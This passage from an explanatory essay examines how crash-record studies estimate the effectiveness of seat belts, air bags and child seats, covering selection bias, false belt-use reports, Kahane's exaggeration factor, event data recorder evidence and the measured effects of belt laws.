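Levitt and Porter also criticise a method they call double pair comparison, but it differs from Evans's. Researchers had used it to evaluate air bags, which were designed to protect people in frontal crashes. It compares the ratio of frontal to non-frontal deaths in cars with and without air bags, so the control is a different kind of crash rather than a different person. Zador and Ciccone, in *Automobile driver fatalities in frontal impacts*, used this method on drivers who died in 1985–91 and found that air bags had reduced frontal deaths by 28%.

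The method assumes that drivers with and without air bags have the same proportion of frontal crashes. Suppose air bags do nothing, but drivers who choose them are more careful and have a quarter fewer frontal crashes. Among drivers without air bags, 600 die in frontal crashes and 400 in other crashes. Among drivers with them, 450 die in frontal crashes and 400 in other crashes. The ratio of frontal deaths to other deaths falls from 1.5 to 1.125, so air bags appear to be 25% effective.

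Levitt and Porter found signs of this in their data. Careful drivers are more likely to be hit than to hit somebody else, and in two-car crashes the ratio of frontal to non-frontal impacts was 72% lower for sober drivers. Drivers with air bags were also 19% less likely to have been drinking, according to the police. In their sample, the frontal comparison gave an air bag effectiveness of 42% in direct frontal crashes. Their own method gave 16% for cars and 17% for light trucks in those crashes, and about 9% across all crashes.

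This objection doesn't apply to Evans's method, because both of its death counts come from the same cars. If belted drivers have fewer frontal crashes, so do their passengers. The occupant version can also evaluate air bags, because millions of American cars had one only for the driver. Cummings, McKnight and colleagues compared 51,031 driver–passenger pairs from crashes in 1990–2000 in *Association of driver air bags with driver fatality*. They found that an air bag reduced the driver's risk of death by 8%, close to Levitt and Porter's 9%, and estimated that belts were 65% effective. The two methods handle selection differently but gave similar results for both devices on records from the same decade. Neither corrected for false reports of belt use.

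Fatal-only records can also hide harm. In *Who Wants Airbags?*, Meyer and Finney used a federal sample that includes crashes everybody survived and concluded that air bags had killed more people than they had saved. When Meyer limited the data to crashes with a death, air bags appeared to save lives, according to the University of Georgia's *More harm than good*. Meyer attributed the extra deaths to low-speed crashes in which people wore no belt.

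FARS includes low-speed crashes in which an air bag kills someone, but not similar crashes that everybody survived in cars without air bags, so a comparison of death rates could miss the harm. Comparing occupant pairs would capture it, because a driver killed by the air bag counts as a driver death. The 8% reduction is therefore net of such deaths. Meyer and Finney's data were also incomplete for more than half of the eligible crash records, and using more of the available data can reverse the result.

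### Child seats and seat belts

Child seats led to a longer dispute over the same records. If seats save more children than belts do, more of the children in seats will be missing from FARS, and the seats' advantage will look smaller than it is.

*Evidence that Seat Belts are as Effective as Child Safety Seats* (Levitt, 2005) used FARS records for 1975–2003 to compare the two for children aged 2 to 6, the ages at which both were common. Of the unrestrained children, 29.3% died, compared with 18.2% of those in child seats, 19.4% of those in lap and shoulder belts and 16.7% of those in lap belts alone. With the fullest set of controls, child seats and lap and shoulder belts each lowered the chance of death by 13.2 percentage points. Levitt then kept only two-car crashes with a death in the other car, and still found no significant difference between child seats and lap and shoulder belts. Levitt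 saw little justification for laws that require child seats from the age of two.

The correction raised the estimated benefit of every restraint. Without the correction or controls, child seats cut deaths by an estimated 0.112/0.293 = 38%. With the correction, the estimated reduction ranged from 44% to 67%, depending on the type of restraint and the controls. Levitt notes that these figures are comparable with earlier NHTSA estimates from double pair comparison, which for children aged 1 to 4 in cars were 54% for child seats and 47% for belts. This agreement is some evidence that double pair comparison had avoided the selection problem.

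However, selection could hardly have hidden a large advantage of child seats over belts. Take 1,000 belted children in FARS crashes, of whom 194 died, and suppose that child seats would have prevented a fifth of those deaths. Then 155 would have died. At most 39 crashes would have dropped out of the file, if nobody else had died in them, leaving 961 children and a death rate of 16.1%. That is 17% lower than the belted rate, so most of the 20% advantage would still be visible. The actual gap, before any controls, was 6%. Selection matters less for children than for lone drivers because a child always travels with somebody else, and Levitt's crashes involved 5.5 people on average.

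Other researchers did find an advantage. Elliott and colleagues combined FARS with the federal sample of towaway crashes, fatal or not. They reported in 2006 that child restraints cut the risk of death by 21% relative to belts at ages 2 to 6, or by 28% if seriously misused restraints were excluded. The 95% interval for the 21% figure included zero. *A propensity score approach to estimating child restraint effectiveness in preventing mortality* gives smaller reductions of 17% and 22%. It weights children by how likely they were to be in a child restraint, and states that fatal-only records pull the estimate towards no difference while differences between drivers can push it the other way.

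Matched-cohort studies gave results closer to Levitt's. Cummings and McKnight describe one in *Accounting for vehicle, crash, and occupant characteristics in traffic crash studies*. In that 2009 study, Rice and colleagues reported that a child seat roughly halved the risk of death relative to a belt for children under two. From age 2 the difference was small, with relative risks of 0.93 at age 2, 1.05 at age 3, 0.89 at ages 4 and 5, and 1.15 at ages 6 to 8.

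Elliott and colleagues replied that Rice might have biased the result by including adults in the matched groups. Their simulations in *Matched cohort analysis in traffic injury epidemiology* produced relative biases of 5% to 50%, depending on how closely the adult's risk followed the child's. Rice and a colleague then estimated that the relative risk for children aged 3 and under was 0.85 with adults included and 0.94 without them. Including adults made child seats look more effective, so in these data it can't explain why Rice found so little benefit.

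Jones and Ziebarth (2015), in *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)*, reproduced Levitt's results almost exactly and found the same pattern for 2004–11. In their figures for the corrected sample, unrestrained children had a death rate of about 7%. Child seats lowered this by 4.6 percentage points and lap and shoulder belts by 5.2, each with a standard error of about 0.8. If seats prevented a fifth of the deaths that occur with belts, the two death rates would differ by only about 0.4 points, which is hard to detect with standard errors this large.

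The correction doesn't solve the problem of Evans's selective recruitment, which also appears among parents in Jones and Ziebarth's newer data. Almost every child aged 2 to 6 in the FARS crashes of 1980 was unrestrained, but by 2010 fewer than 20% were. Over the same period, the drivers of unrestrained children became younger and more likely to have been drinking. Restraints seemed to become more effective, cutting deaths by about 70% in the corrected data for 2004–11, but Jones and Ziebarth suspect that this was only because the unrestrained children were riding with riskier drivers.

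Estimates for booster seats, which raise a child so that the adult belt fits, show how unstable results from small samples can be. FARS began recording boosters separately in 2008. Anderson and Sandholt's *Booster Seats and Traffic Fatalities among Children* (2016) applied Levitt and Porter's correction to the records for 2008–14. For children aged 6 to 8, it found boosters more than twice as effective as child seats and over 30% more effective than belts. Even before the correction, the sample included only 427 children of those ages in boosters and 145 in child seats. The published version, *Are Booster Seats More Effective than Child Safety Seats or Seat Belts* (2019), added two years of data and found all three restraints equally effective at ages 6 to 9.

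Levitt's results describe child seats as parents actually use them, and NHTSA had estimated in 1996 that more than 80% were incorrectly installed. Seats that protected no better than belts in the records might protect better when correctly installed. However, Levitt also commissioned crash tests with dummies the size of 3- and 6-year-olds, in which belts performed about as well as properly installed seats.

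Doyle and Levitt (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Child Safety Seats and Seat Belts*, used three large samples of crashes reported to the police, including non-fatal ones. They found no apparent difference between child seats and lap and shoulder belts in the two most serious categories of injury, but child seats reduced the least serious category by 25%. People are more likely to report a crash when somebody is hurt, so these samples also have a selection problem, though a milder one than records of fatal crashes.

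## The 1986 jump in the estimates and misreported belt use

Every estimate so far depends on accurate records of who wore a belt, and in the mid-1980s those records became doubtful. The calculation that gave Kahane an effectiveness of 47.8% for 1977–85 gives 61.9% for 1986–99. The estimates rose just as American states began to fine people for not wearing a belt. If the later figure is right, a belted person's risk of death is about 27% lower than the earlier records suggest.

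The newer sample has 70,668 cars that carried a driver and a right-front passenger, at least one of whom died. Kahane left out cars with an air bag only on the driver's side, because their two front seats would not have been about equally dangerous.

| Who wore a belt | Driver deaths, 1986–99 | Passenger deaths, 1986–99 | Driver deaths ÷ passenger deaths, 1986–99 | Same ratio, 1977–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
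| Neither | 23,476 | 23,579 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| Passenger only | 3,934 | 1,622 | 2.425 | 1.655 |
| Driver only | 1,815 | 4,820 | 0.377 | 0.489 |
| Both | 11,225 | 12,901 | 0.870 | 0.826 |

The ratio of driver to passenger deaths hardly changed in cars where both or neither wore a belt, but it changed a great deal where only one did, always in the direction that made belts look more effective. The estimated effectiveness of the driver's belt rose from 50.3% to 63.3%, and that of the passenger's belt from 40.6% to 57.7%.

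### When the estimates rose

Kahane also repeated the calculation for each year separately.

| Year | Effectiveness | Year | Effectiveness | Year | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 49% | 1985 | 55% | 1993 | 60% |
| 1978 | 28% | 1986 | 61% | 1994 | 64% |
| 1979 | 44% | 1987 | 58% | 1995 | 63% |
| 1980 | 38% | 1988 | 61% | 1996 | 65% |
| 1981 | 52% | 1989 | 63% | 1997 | 58% |
| 1982 | 53% | 1990 | 69% | 1998 | 62% |
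| 1983 | 38% | 1991 | 62% | 1999 | 59% |
| 1984 | 46% | 1992 | 60% | | |

Up to 1984 the yearly estimates vary widely because few belted people died each year, but they centre on about 45%. From 1986 on, none is below 58%. By August 1986, 21 states had belt laws, including nine of the ten most populous. People at NHTSA noticed the rise early, since Partyka's estimate from the 1982–87 records was already 55%. Kahane admits to "perhaps a little wishful thinking" that the older estimates had been low by chance, or that belts had improved.

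Better belts can't explain a rise this sudden. New models replace old ones slowly, so an improvement would have raised the estimates over many years. Kahane also compared cars of the same model years, whose belts had not improved between the two periods. For model years 1975–79, estimated effectiveness rose from 48% in the 1977–85 records to 63% in the 1986–99 records. For model years 1980–85, it rose from 47% to 63%. A change in the kinds of crashes people have would also have been gradual.

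### False claims by survivors

NHTSA's explanation is that the laws gave unbelted survivors a reason to lie, while police still recorded the belts of the dead about as well as before. Kahane illustrates the effect with 100 belted and 100 unbelted people in crashes. If 15 of the unbelted survivors falsely say that they wore a belt, the records change like this:

| | Truth: unbelted | Truth: belted | Records: "unbelted" | Records: "belted" |
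|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 20 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Survived | 80 | 89 | 65 | 104 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 85 | 115 |
| Death rate | 20% | 11% | 23.5% | 9.6% |

The true effectiveness is 1 − 11/20 = 45%, but the records give 1 − 9.6/23.5 = 59%. The false claims move survivors from the unbelted group to the belted one, which raises the recorded death rate of the unbelted and lowers that of the belted.

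Recording people in the wrong group is called *misclassification*, and its effect depends on whose records are wrong. In the example, police misrecord only survivors. If they had also misrecorded the same share of the unbelted dead, the estimate would have fallen to 38% instead of rising, because the "belted" group would then include unbelted people who died at the unbelted rate. Much of the dispute over the 1986 jump is about which of these errors the records contain.

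### The universal exaggeration factor

The later records were too valuable to throw away. They contain 13,040 deaths of belted drivers, against 1,027 in the records for 1977–85. Kahane's remedy was to assume that the early figure was right and that false claims had produced the whole of the difference. The correction is then the ratio of the two relative risks:

(100 − 47.81) / (100 − 61.89) = 1.369

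Kahane named it the *universal exaggeration factor*. An effectiveness of E* calculated from the later records becomes

E = 100 − 1.369 × (100 − E*)

For example, the 1986–99 records give an effectiveness estimate of 82% for rollovers, which the formula reduces to 75%. The factor only rescales one set of estimates to match another and does not measure how many people lied.

To justify calling the factor universal, Kahane calculated it separately for many groups of crashes, comparing the early and late estimates for each group.

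| Group | 1977–85 | 1986–99 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crashes | 64% | 71% | 1.26 |
| Crashes between vehicles | 35% | 52% | 1.35 |
| Frontal impacts | 43% | 64% | 1.55 |
| Side impacts | 34% | 48% | 1.26 |
| Rollovers | 75% | 82% | 1.38 |
| Drivers who had been drinking or showed other antisocial behaviour | 54% | 66% | 1.36 |
| Other drivers | 43% | 59% | 1.38 |

Splitting the cars by the age or sex of the two people gave factors from 1.22 to 1.76. When Kahane split the records at random into tenths, the factors ranged more widely, from 0.86 to 1.84, so the groups differ by no more than chance would produce. Because chance alone produces such a wide range, the test could miss a fairly large real difference.

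Of the 20 states with the most car occupant deaths, 19 had 1986–99 estimates between 55% and 69%, and South Carolina's was 45%. Kahane had expected a wider spread, with some states near the true 45% and others near 80% or 90%, because penalties and enforcement varied and some police forces might have questioned drivers harder than others. The factors for the states ranged more widely than these estimates, from 0.89 in Virginia to 3.58 in Indiana, but that spread comes from the early years. Indiana's early estimate was minus 60%, which would mean belts increased the risk of death, because only a few belted people had died there.

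Kahane took the uniformity to mean that people exaggerate their belt use to about the same degree everywhere. It could also mean that they exaggerate little. If the later records were roughly right, the estimates would agree from state to state whatever the fines were, and we would not need to assume that drivers in very different places lied equally often.

The factor is also sensitive to the choice of years. Without 1985, when the estimate was 55%, higher than in any earlier year, the factor would be 1.452 and the final estimate for cars would drop from 45% to 42%. Chance matters more than the choice of years, because the factor depends on the few belted deaths of 1977–85 and accounts for over 90% of the measurable sampling error in Kahane's 45%. The 70,668 newer cases therefore add almost no information about the overall effectiveness of belts in cars. Kahane acknowledges this, and concedes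 that the method has an element of "assuming what we are trying to prove".

### A check that does not use the factor

For this reason Kahane looked for a way to estimate effectiveness from the belts of the dead alone, without relying on what survivors said. Let U be the share of people wearing belts in crashes that would have killed them unbelted, and D the share wearing belts among those who died. If belts prevent a fraction E of the deaths, the odds that a dead person was belted are (1 − E) times the odds for everybody in such crashes, so

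E = 1 − [D / (1 − D)] / [U / (1 − U)]

If half of the dead wore belts and 65% of everybody at risk did, E is 1 − 1/1.86 = 46%.

FARS supplies D, but U can't be observed because it includes people whom belts saved. Kahane's idea was to find a group of crash victims who buckle up as often as people in ordinary traffic, so that roadside surveys could be used for U. That group can't be everyone who died. Of the front-seat occupants killed in 1991–99, 36.6% wore belts, against 62.9% on the road. This would give an effectiveness of 66%, but that estimate has the usual fault of attributing the effect of careful driving to belts.

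Kahane could not use the police's judgement of fault to pick out drivers who were not to blame for their crash, though such drivers seemed a natural choice because anybody can be hit by somebody else. In head-on collisions between two vehicles, the police had blamed 65% of the drivers who died but only 32% of those who survived. Which driver dies should depend on things like the vehicles' weights and the drivers' ages, and hardly at all on who crossed the line, so the police had apparently tended to blame the dead driver.

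Kahane excluded drivers with signs of risky habits, along with their passengers. These drivers were reported to have used alcohol or drugs, had no valid licence, had several recent convictions or crashes, or had been racing, fleeing the police or driving recklessly. Kahane also kept only crashes between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., when the surveys take place. Some state surveys had skipped pickups, passengers or minor roads, so Kahane adjusted for these gaps and gave more weight to rural roads, where more people die.

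In crashes between vehicles, this left 37,713 dead car occupants, 57.5% of them belted, while average belt use was about 64% in the adjusted surveys. The table compares the results with double pair comparison for the same kinds of crash. The last column shows the double pair estimate with the factor removed.

| Daytime crashes without risky drivers | Roadside check | Double pair, with factor | Double pair, without factor |
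|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, crashes between vehicles | 25% | 29% | 48% |
| Cars, all crashes | 36% | 38% | 55% |
| Light trucks, crashes between vehicles | 39% | 42% | 58% |
| Light trucks, all crashes | 51% | 52% | 65% |

The percentages are low because these crashes include few rollovers, in which belts are most effective. Scaled up to all crashes, they imply an effectiveness of 42% or 43% for cars and 58% or 59% for light trucks.

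This is the best evidence for NHTSA's position that does not assume the position is correct, and all four comparisons support the corrected figures. However, the result depends heavily on U. For the uncorrected 48% to be right, 72% of the careful daytime drivers in the first row would have to have worn belts, instead of 64%. That is plausible for people selected for their good records. Partyka estimated that 51.5% of sober drivers with no previous crashes who were in weekday daytime crashes wore belts in 1987–88, assuming an effectiveness of only 45%. Observers in 19 cities counted 44% belt use on the road in the same period. The method also requires that police correctly recorded whether the dead wore belts.

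### Random errors in the old records

Cummings, Wells and Rivara (2003), in *Estimating seat belt effectiveness using matched-pair cohort methods*, estimated a relative risk of 0.39 for 1986–98 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.41), where studies of older data had found about 0.55. They thought instead that the new figure was closer to the truth and that the older estimates had understated how well belts work.

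The counts in Kahane's 1986–99 table lead to the same number. In cars where exactly one of the two people wore a belt, 1,815 + 1,622 = 3,437 belted people and 4,820 + 3,934 = 8,754 unbelted people died, so the Mantel–Haenszel relative risk is

3,437 / 8,754 = 0.39

The same calculation gave 0.53 for 1977–85. The two sides therefore agree about the arithmetic and disagree about which period's records to believe.

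Cummings and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that different methods of analysis, newer cars or a changing mix of crashes had caused the gap. They accepted that false claims of belt use might explain part of it, but argued that some misclassification unrelated to who lived or died could explain all of it. Such errors bias a relative risk towards 1, and the bias is largest when few people wear belts.

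An invented example shows why. In it, 10,000 people are in crashes where the chance of dying is 20% without a belt and 8% with one, so belts are 60% effective. The police wrongly record 4% of the unbelted people as belted, among both those who died and those who survived.

| | 10% wear belts | 70% wear belts |
|---|---|---|
| People who really wore belts | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Deaths among them | 80 | 560 |
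| Unbelted people recorded as belted | 360 | 120 |
| Deaths among them | 72 | 24 |
| Death rate of everybody recorded as belted | 152 / 1,360 = 11.2% | 584 / 7,120 = 8.2% |
| Death rate of everybody recorded as unbelted | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated effectiveness | 44% | 59% |

The belt and the quality of the records are the same in each column, but when only 10% of people wear belts, over a quarter of those recorded as belted are not wearing one. So few people in the 1977–85 records wore belts that a small error could have hidden much of the belt's benefit.

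### How little error either account needs

The pairs make it possible to work out roughly how many mistakes each account requires. In the 1977–85 data, police recorded neither person as belted in 27,972 cars. Suppose there were another 380 cars in which neither person wore a belt, but the police mistakenly recorded one of the two, picked at random, as belted. The person they recorded as belted was as likely to die as the other one, so these cars would have added about 226 deaths to each side of the comparison. Removing them turns 514/963 into

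288 / 737 = 0.39

An error in 1.3% of the cars where nobody wore a belt is enough to reconcile the old records with the new estimate.

False claims need not be common either. In the 1986–99 data there were roughly 32,000 cars in which one unbelted person died and the other survived and appears in the records as unbelted, if both people died as often as in the earlier period. Now suppose that in another 2,300 such cars the survivor claimed to have worn a belt. Each of these cars would appear in the table as one with a belted survivor and an unbelted death. Without them the relative risk is

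3,437 / (8,754 − 2,300) = 0.53

which is the old figure. So if about 7% of these survivors lied, and everybody else's belt use was right, there is nothing left to explain.

Nobody could rule out errors of either size by intuition, so the question is whether the two accounts predict different things.

The timing of the rise separates the two explanations less than it seems to. Kahane's main argument is that the estimates rose all at once, as the laws came in, and then stayed flat. But belt use also rose quickly, to 37% by 1986. With the 4% error rate of the invented example, an effectiveness of 60% would appear as 44% when belt use was 10%, 56% when it was 37% and 59% when it was 70%. Random errors would therefore also have produced most of the rise by 1986. After that they would have added about three points, which the swings from year to year would easily hide.

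States without belt laws offer a better test, because people there had no fine to avoid. If false claims caused the jump, the estimates from those states should have stayed near 0.55. For 1986–98 Cummings and colleagues found 0.45, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.52, which excludes 0.55 and so counts against false claims as a full explanation. The result fits random errors fairly well, because fewer people wore belts in those states and the estimate should therefore be somewhat weaker than 0.39. It does not rule out false claims, since drivers may also lie out of embarrassment or with an insurance claim in mind.

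If survivors had falsely told police they were belted, a more careful investigation should find a weaker effect. In *Association of seat belt use with death* (2002), Cummings compared police records with those of trained investigators for 1,689 pairs of adults from the federal sample of towaway crashes in 1988–2000. In each pair at least one person had died. The investigators established belt use by inspecting the vehicle for 92% of the people, by confidential interview for 5% and from medical or autopsy reports for 3%. Their records gave a relative risk of death of 0.36 (0.29 to 0.46) for belted compared with unbelted people, and so did the police records.

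The agreement between the two records is weaker evidence against NHTSA than it first appears, because both could be wrong in the same way. A false statement to an officer should not change the marks on a belt, but investigators usually know who died before they decide who wore a belt. A belt does not always leave marks, and where the evidence is unclear, it is natural to suppose that the survivor was the one wearing it. Finding out whether either record was right required a measure of belt use that did not depend on anyone's statement or judgment.

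### Belt use according to the car

Event data recorders began to appear in General Motors cars of model year 1994. They store data about a crash, such as the change in speed and whether the driver's buckle was fastened. By the 2015 model year, almost every new car and light truck in the United States had one.

Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, used data from recorders that investigators had read for the federal towaway sample between 2002 and 2015. The data included a definite belt status from both the recorder and the investigator for 7,786 drivers, and the two sources differed greatly.

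| Year | Observed on the road | Police reports | Investigators | Recorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 76% | 94% | 80% | 60% |
| 2005 | 83% | 97% | 86% | 56% |
| 2010 | 86% | 98% | 90% | 72% |
| 2015 | 89% | 97% | 83% | 75% |

Drivers in serious crashes should be belted less often than the average driver in daytime roadside surveys. Belt use in the recorder data is typically 14 percentage points below the surveys, as expected. Belt use in the police reports is above the surveys in every year, which alone makes the police reports hard to believe.

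The individual cases show who is behind the difference. For 7,033 of the drivers, Kahane could compare the recorder with the police report.

| According to the recorder | Moderate or worse injury, or death | Minor or no injury |
|---|---|---|
| Unbelted drivers | 629 | 1,380 |
| Of these, belted in the police report | 345 (55%) | 1,216 (88%) |
| Belted drivers | 806 | 4,218 |
| Of these, unbelted in the police report | 32 (4%) | 58 (1%) |

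Nearly all the errors are in one direction, and they are most common among the people who were least hurt, as NHTSA had predicted. Random errors would be about as common among the badly injured as among the unhurt.

The errors greatly affect estimates from these data. The rate of moderate or worse injury was 73% lower for belted drivers than for unbelted drivers when belt use came from the police reports, and 38% lower when it came from the recorders. Neither number is a good estimate of effectiveness, because the comparison ignores crash severity. But both cover the same drivers and crashes, so the gap between them comes entirely from the belt records.

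The recorder data also weaken the argument that relies on the trained investigators. In 2002–08, when investigators seldom used the recorder, they listed as belted 613 of the 1,261 drivers whose recorders showed them unbelted, almost half. They listed as unbelted only 55 of the 2,369 whose recorders showed them belted. They did better with unbelted drivers who had moderate or worse injuries, misjudging 120 of 409. After training in 2010, they nearly always followed the recorder. In vehicles whose recorders they had read, the apparent injury reduction from belts fell from 63% in 2002–08 to 32% in 2009–15. In the other vehicles, where they still used the old methods, it was 74% in the earlier years and 76% in the later ones. Inspecting a vehicle was evidently not a reliable way to tell who was belted, at least in crashes that most people survive.

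The recorders have faults too. Some early models defaulted to "not used" if a violent impact cut their power, and a recorder can't detect whether somebody has fastened the belt behind their back. Of the 1,676 vehicles with more than one reading for the driver from the same crash, 44 had readings that contradicted each other, and Kahane counted those drivers as belted. The sample also includes only vehicles whose owners let investigators read the recorder, about a third of those that had one. These problems seem too small to explain why police recorded 1,216 unhurt drivers as belted when their buckles were open.

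### Recorders in fatal crashes

The dispute is about deaths, for which the data are much more limited. Kahane matched vehicles, drivers and dates to link the recorder data to 411 drivers in FARS for whom both sources gave a definite belt status.

| According to the recorder | Drivers who died | Drivers who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Unbelted | 141 | 49 |
| Of these, belted in FARS | 27 (19%) | 37 (76%) |
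| Belted | 114 | 107 |
| Of these, unbelted in FARS | 13 (11%) | 1 (1%) |

The results for survivors match what NHTSA said, but the records for drivers who died contain errors in both directions, of the kind Cummings and colleagues had in mind. Those errors are also far more frequent than the 1.3% that would reconcile the two periods. However, they come from 2002–15. Cars in 1977–85 had no recorders, so nobody can test directly whether police made similar mistakes then, when hardly anyone wore a belt and officers had little reason to assume that one had been on.

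FARS listed 128 of the 255 dead drivers as belted (50%), and the recorders listed 114 (45%). This matters for Kahane's roadside check, which assumes that the recorded belt use of the dead is correct. If police had overstated it by the same five or six points in the 1990s, the true belted share in the first row of that analysis would have been about 52% instead of 57.5%, and the estimate for cars in crashes between vehicles would rise from 25% to 40%. That is at least halfway from the corrected double pair figure of 29% to the uncorrected 48%. The size of this shift is uncertain because a recorder that loses power in a violent crash could list a belted driver as unbelted. The recorder and FARS disagreed for 24% of drivers in vehicles of model years 1994–2002 and 12% in newer ones, which is consistent with errors in early recorders, though lower belt use in the earlier years explains part of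 the difference.

We also can't simply apply the survivors' 76% to double pair comparison. Kahane's survivors include drivers in crashes that killed someone in another vehicle. In the pairs, the survivor sat next to someone who died, so the crash was violent for that car, and the survivor was more likely to be hurt and still in the seat when help arrived. Kahane's counts for 1986–99 rule out a 76% rate in the pairs. There were 8,754 unbelted deaths in cars with one person recorded as belted. Even if the person beside every one of them had falsely claimed to be belted, these false claims would account for only about a fifth of all the unbelted people who survived beside an unbelted death.

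A direct answer would require pairs with recorder data for both people, and there were almost none. Many early recorders did not register the passenger's belt, and most drivers were alone. Among the linked cars with a passenger and known belt use for both people, each cell of the double pair table had ten or fewer deaths, and one had none.

Kahane therefore tried a cruder comparison, using the death rate of drivers within FARS. Sample selection rules this rate out as a measure of effectiveness, but it can still show how much the source of the belt records matters. According to FARS, 90.7% of the unbelted drivers and 47.2% of the belted ones died, a ratio of 0.521. According to the recorders the figures were 74.2% and 51.6%, a ratio of 0.695. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives

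0.695 / 0.521 = 1.335

with 95% bounds of about 1.20 and 1.48. That is remarkably close to 1.369, but Kahane warns against reading much into it, since the two factors correct different kinds of calculation. When Kahane applied the cruder comparison to FARS records from before and after the belt laws, the factor was only 1.18. One explanation Kahane offers is that some survivors were already making false claims before 1985. In that case even the early estimate, on which the official 45% rests, would be too high.

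The recorder data show that the belt records of 2002–15 were wrong in the way NHTSA described. Estimates that use those records without correction overstate how well belts work, as does the relative risk of 0.39 if records from the 1990s had similar errors. The recorder data don't show the size of the overstatement. Random errors in the old records would have made the 45% estimate too low, early false claims of belt use would have made it too high, and both may have occurred.

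Kahane considered dropping the factor, revising it and leaving it alone, and recommended keeping 1.369 "more by default than as a positive conclusion", along with the official effectiveness estimates of 45% for cars and 60% for light trucks. A new estimate would need roughly ten times as many linked cases, and the difficulty is collecting the data. About 57% of the vehicles on the road had a recorder by 2015, but when NHTSA staff checked the files for 65 of the linked fatal-crash cases from 2014 and 2015, they found no mention of the recorder in any of them. Belt-use reporting in FARS had not improved on its own either. Without the factor, double pair comparison still gave about 60% for cars and 75% for light trucks in every year from 2002 to 2016, whether or not the vehicles had recorders.

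## What belt laws show about whole populations

Researchers can use belt laws to check estimates of belt effectiveness without relying on what survivors tell the police. The death count includes everyone killed, whatever the police recorded about belt use, and roadside observers measure how many people wear belts. If belts prevent 41% of deaths among wearers, deaths should fall after a law increases belt use.

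Deaths should fall by much less than 41% after a belt law. Some people wore belts before the law and some still refuse afterwards, so only part of the population changes its behavior. Safer drivers also take up belts first, and they would have had fewer fatal crashes anyway.

### Forecasting the effect of a law

Suppose 1,000 drivers a year would die in some state if nobody wore a belt, and all drivers are equally likely to crash. When 20% wear belts, the belts save 0.41 × 200 = 82 drivers and 918 die. When 40% wear them, the belts save 164 and 836 die. The increase in use has cut deaths by 82/918, or 8.9%. If u₁ and u₂ are the wearing rates before and after the law, and E is the belt's effectiveness as a fraction, the fractional fall in deaths is

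F = E(u₂ − u₁) / (1 − E u₁)

Evans gives this simple formula and then corrects it for selective recruitment. The correction uses the ranking of drivers from most to least willing to wear a belt. Evans had estimated that unbelted drivers got into trouble 1.53 times as often as belted ones when 14% wore belts, but one ratio can't show how risk climbs along the whole ranking, so a smooth curve has to fill the gap. Evans's formula amounts to assuming that a driver at position x, from 0 for the most willing to 1 for the least, has a risk proportional to 1 + 3kx². Setting k = 0.4692 reproduces the ratio of 1.53. The last driver to buckle up then has about 2.4 times the risk of the first. Adding up the risks gives

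F = E(u₂ − u₁)[1 + k(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²)] / [1 + k − E u₁(1 + k u₁²)]

With k = 0 this becomes the simple formula again.

With selective recruitment, the most willing 20% of drivers in the example would account for 139 of the 1,000 deaths instead of 200, and the next 20% for 154. Belts would save 57 drivers at 20% use and 120 at 40% use, so raising use from 20% to 40% would cut deaths from 943 to 880, a drop of 6.7% instead of the simple formula's 8.9%. At high wearing rates, selective recruitment makes the predicted drop larger, because the last people to buckle up have the most crashes. Going from 90% to 100% would cut deaths by 9.7%, compared with 6.5% on the simple formula.

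A 6.7% fall in deaths is hard to detect in a single state. If 400 people covered by the law die there each year, it means 27 fewer deaths, but the difference between two years' totals varies by about 28 through chance alone. Evans thinks early supporters of belt laws promised far larger reductions, and that people then had to explain why those reductions never appeared. One explanation was that belted drivers take more risks.

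### Forecasts and outcomes

The British law of 31 January 1983 provides the clearest test because belt use rose quickly from about 40% to 90%, observers tracked it at 55 sites, and the country had more than 16 million cars. Deaths among the people the law covered were 23% lower in the 11 months after January 1983 than in the 11 months before it.

A simple count like this also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. Scott and Willis (1985), in *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*, allowed for trends, seasons and traffic, and found about 20% fewer deaths and serious injuries among drivers and 30% fewer among front passengers. The transport department was responsible for both the law and its evaluation, so the work of two outside statisticians is more independent evidence. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects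 of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, modelled the monthly figures and estimated that when the law began, deaths fell by 18% among drivers and 25% among front passengers, about 20% together. Anyone can repeat the analysis with the free statistics program R, which includes the series, described in R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths*.

The American evidence comes from many smaller changes. Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, studied the first eight states to pass laws, using monthly deaths per mile travelled from 1976 to mid-1986. They analysed each state alone and then relative to a neighbour without a law. Each analysis found a significant fall in three states, but only New York's fall was significant in both. New Jersey's fall was not significant on its own, and was 24.5% relative to Maryland. They then aligned the eight states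 by the month each law began and pooled them, which gave a fall of 8.7%. Three other analyses that pooled American states found falls of 6%, 7% and 7%.

The table compares these results with the forecasts for a belt that is 41% effective. In states with primary enforcement, police may stop a driver just for being unbelted. In states with secondary enforcement, they may ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the driver for something else.

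| Law | Belt use | Estimated fall in front-seat deaths | Simple formula | With selective recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 40% to 90% | 20% | 24.5% | 25.8% |
| First eight US states | 16% to 45% | 8.7% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| US states, secondary enforcement | 16% to 40% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| US states, primary enforcement | 16% to 55% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |

Selective recruitment brings the American forecasts much closer to the outcomes, but every forecast is still too high. Evans attributes the excess to observers counting belts in daylight. In the FARS records for 1975–83, drivers killed at night were about 60% as likely to be belted as those killed by day. The forecast for Britain drops to 21% if true use was a tenth below the roadside figures, and to 17% if it was a fifth below. The actual figure was 20%. Evans made this adjustment after seeing the gap, so the agreement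 is not further evidence for the formula. The adjustment does show that the forecasts are uncertain by several percentage points.

Switzerland provides a different kind of evidence because its belt law lapsed and was later restored. Belts became compulsory in January 1976, but the requirement lapsed in late 1977 after a petition and a court case. A new law followed, in November 1980 according to Evans and in July 1981 according to Wagenaar and colleagues. Among drivers in towns, belt use was 89% just after the original law, 33% in September 1978 and 62% in 1982. Evans reports clear effects on casualties at every change in the law. Safer cars or better hospitals are very unlikely to explain effects that reversed each time the law did, though they could explain a steady decline in deaths.

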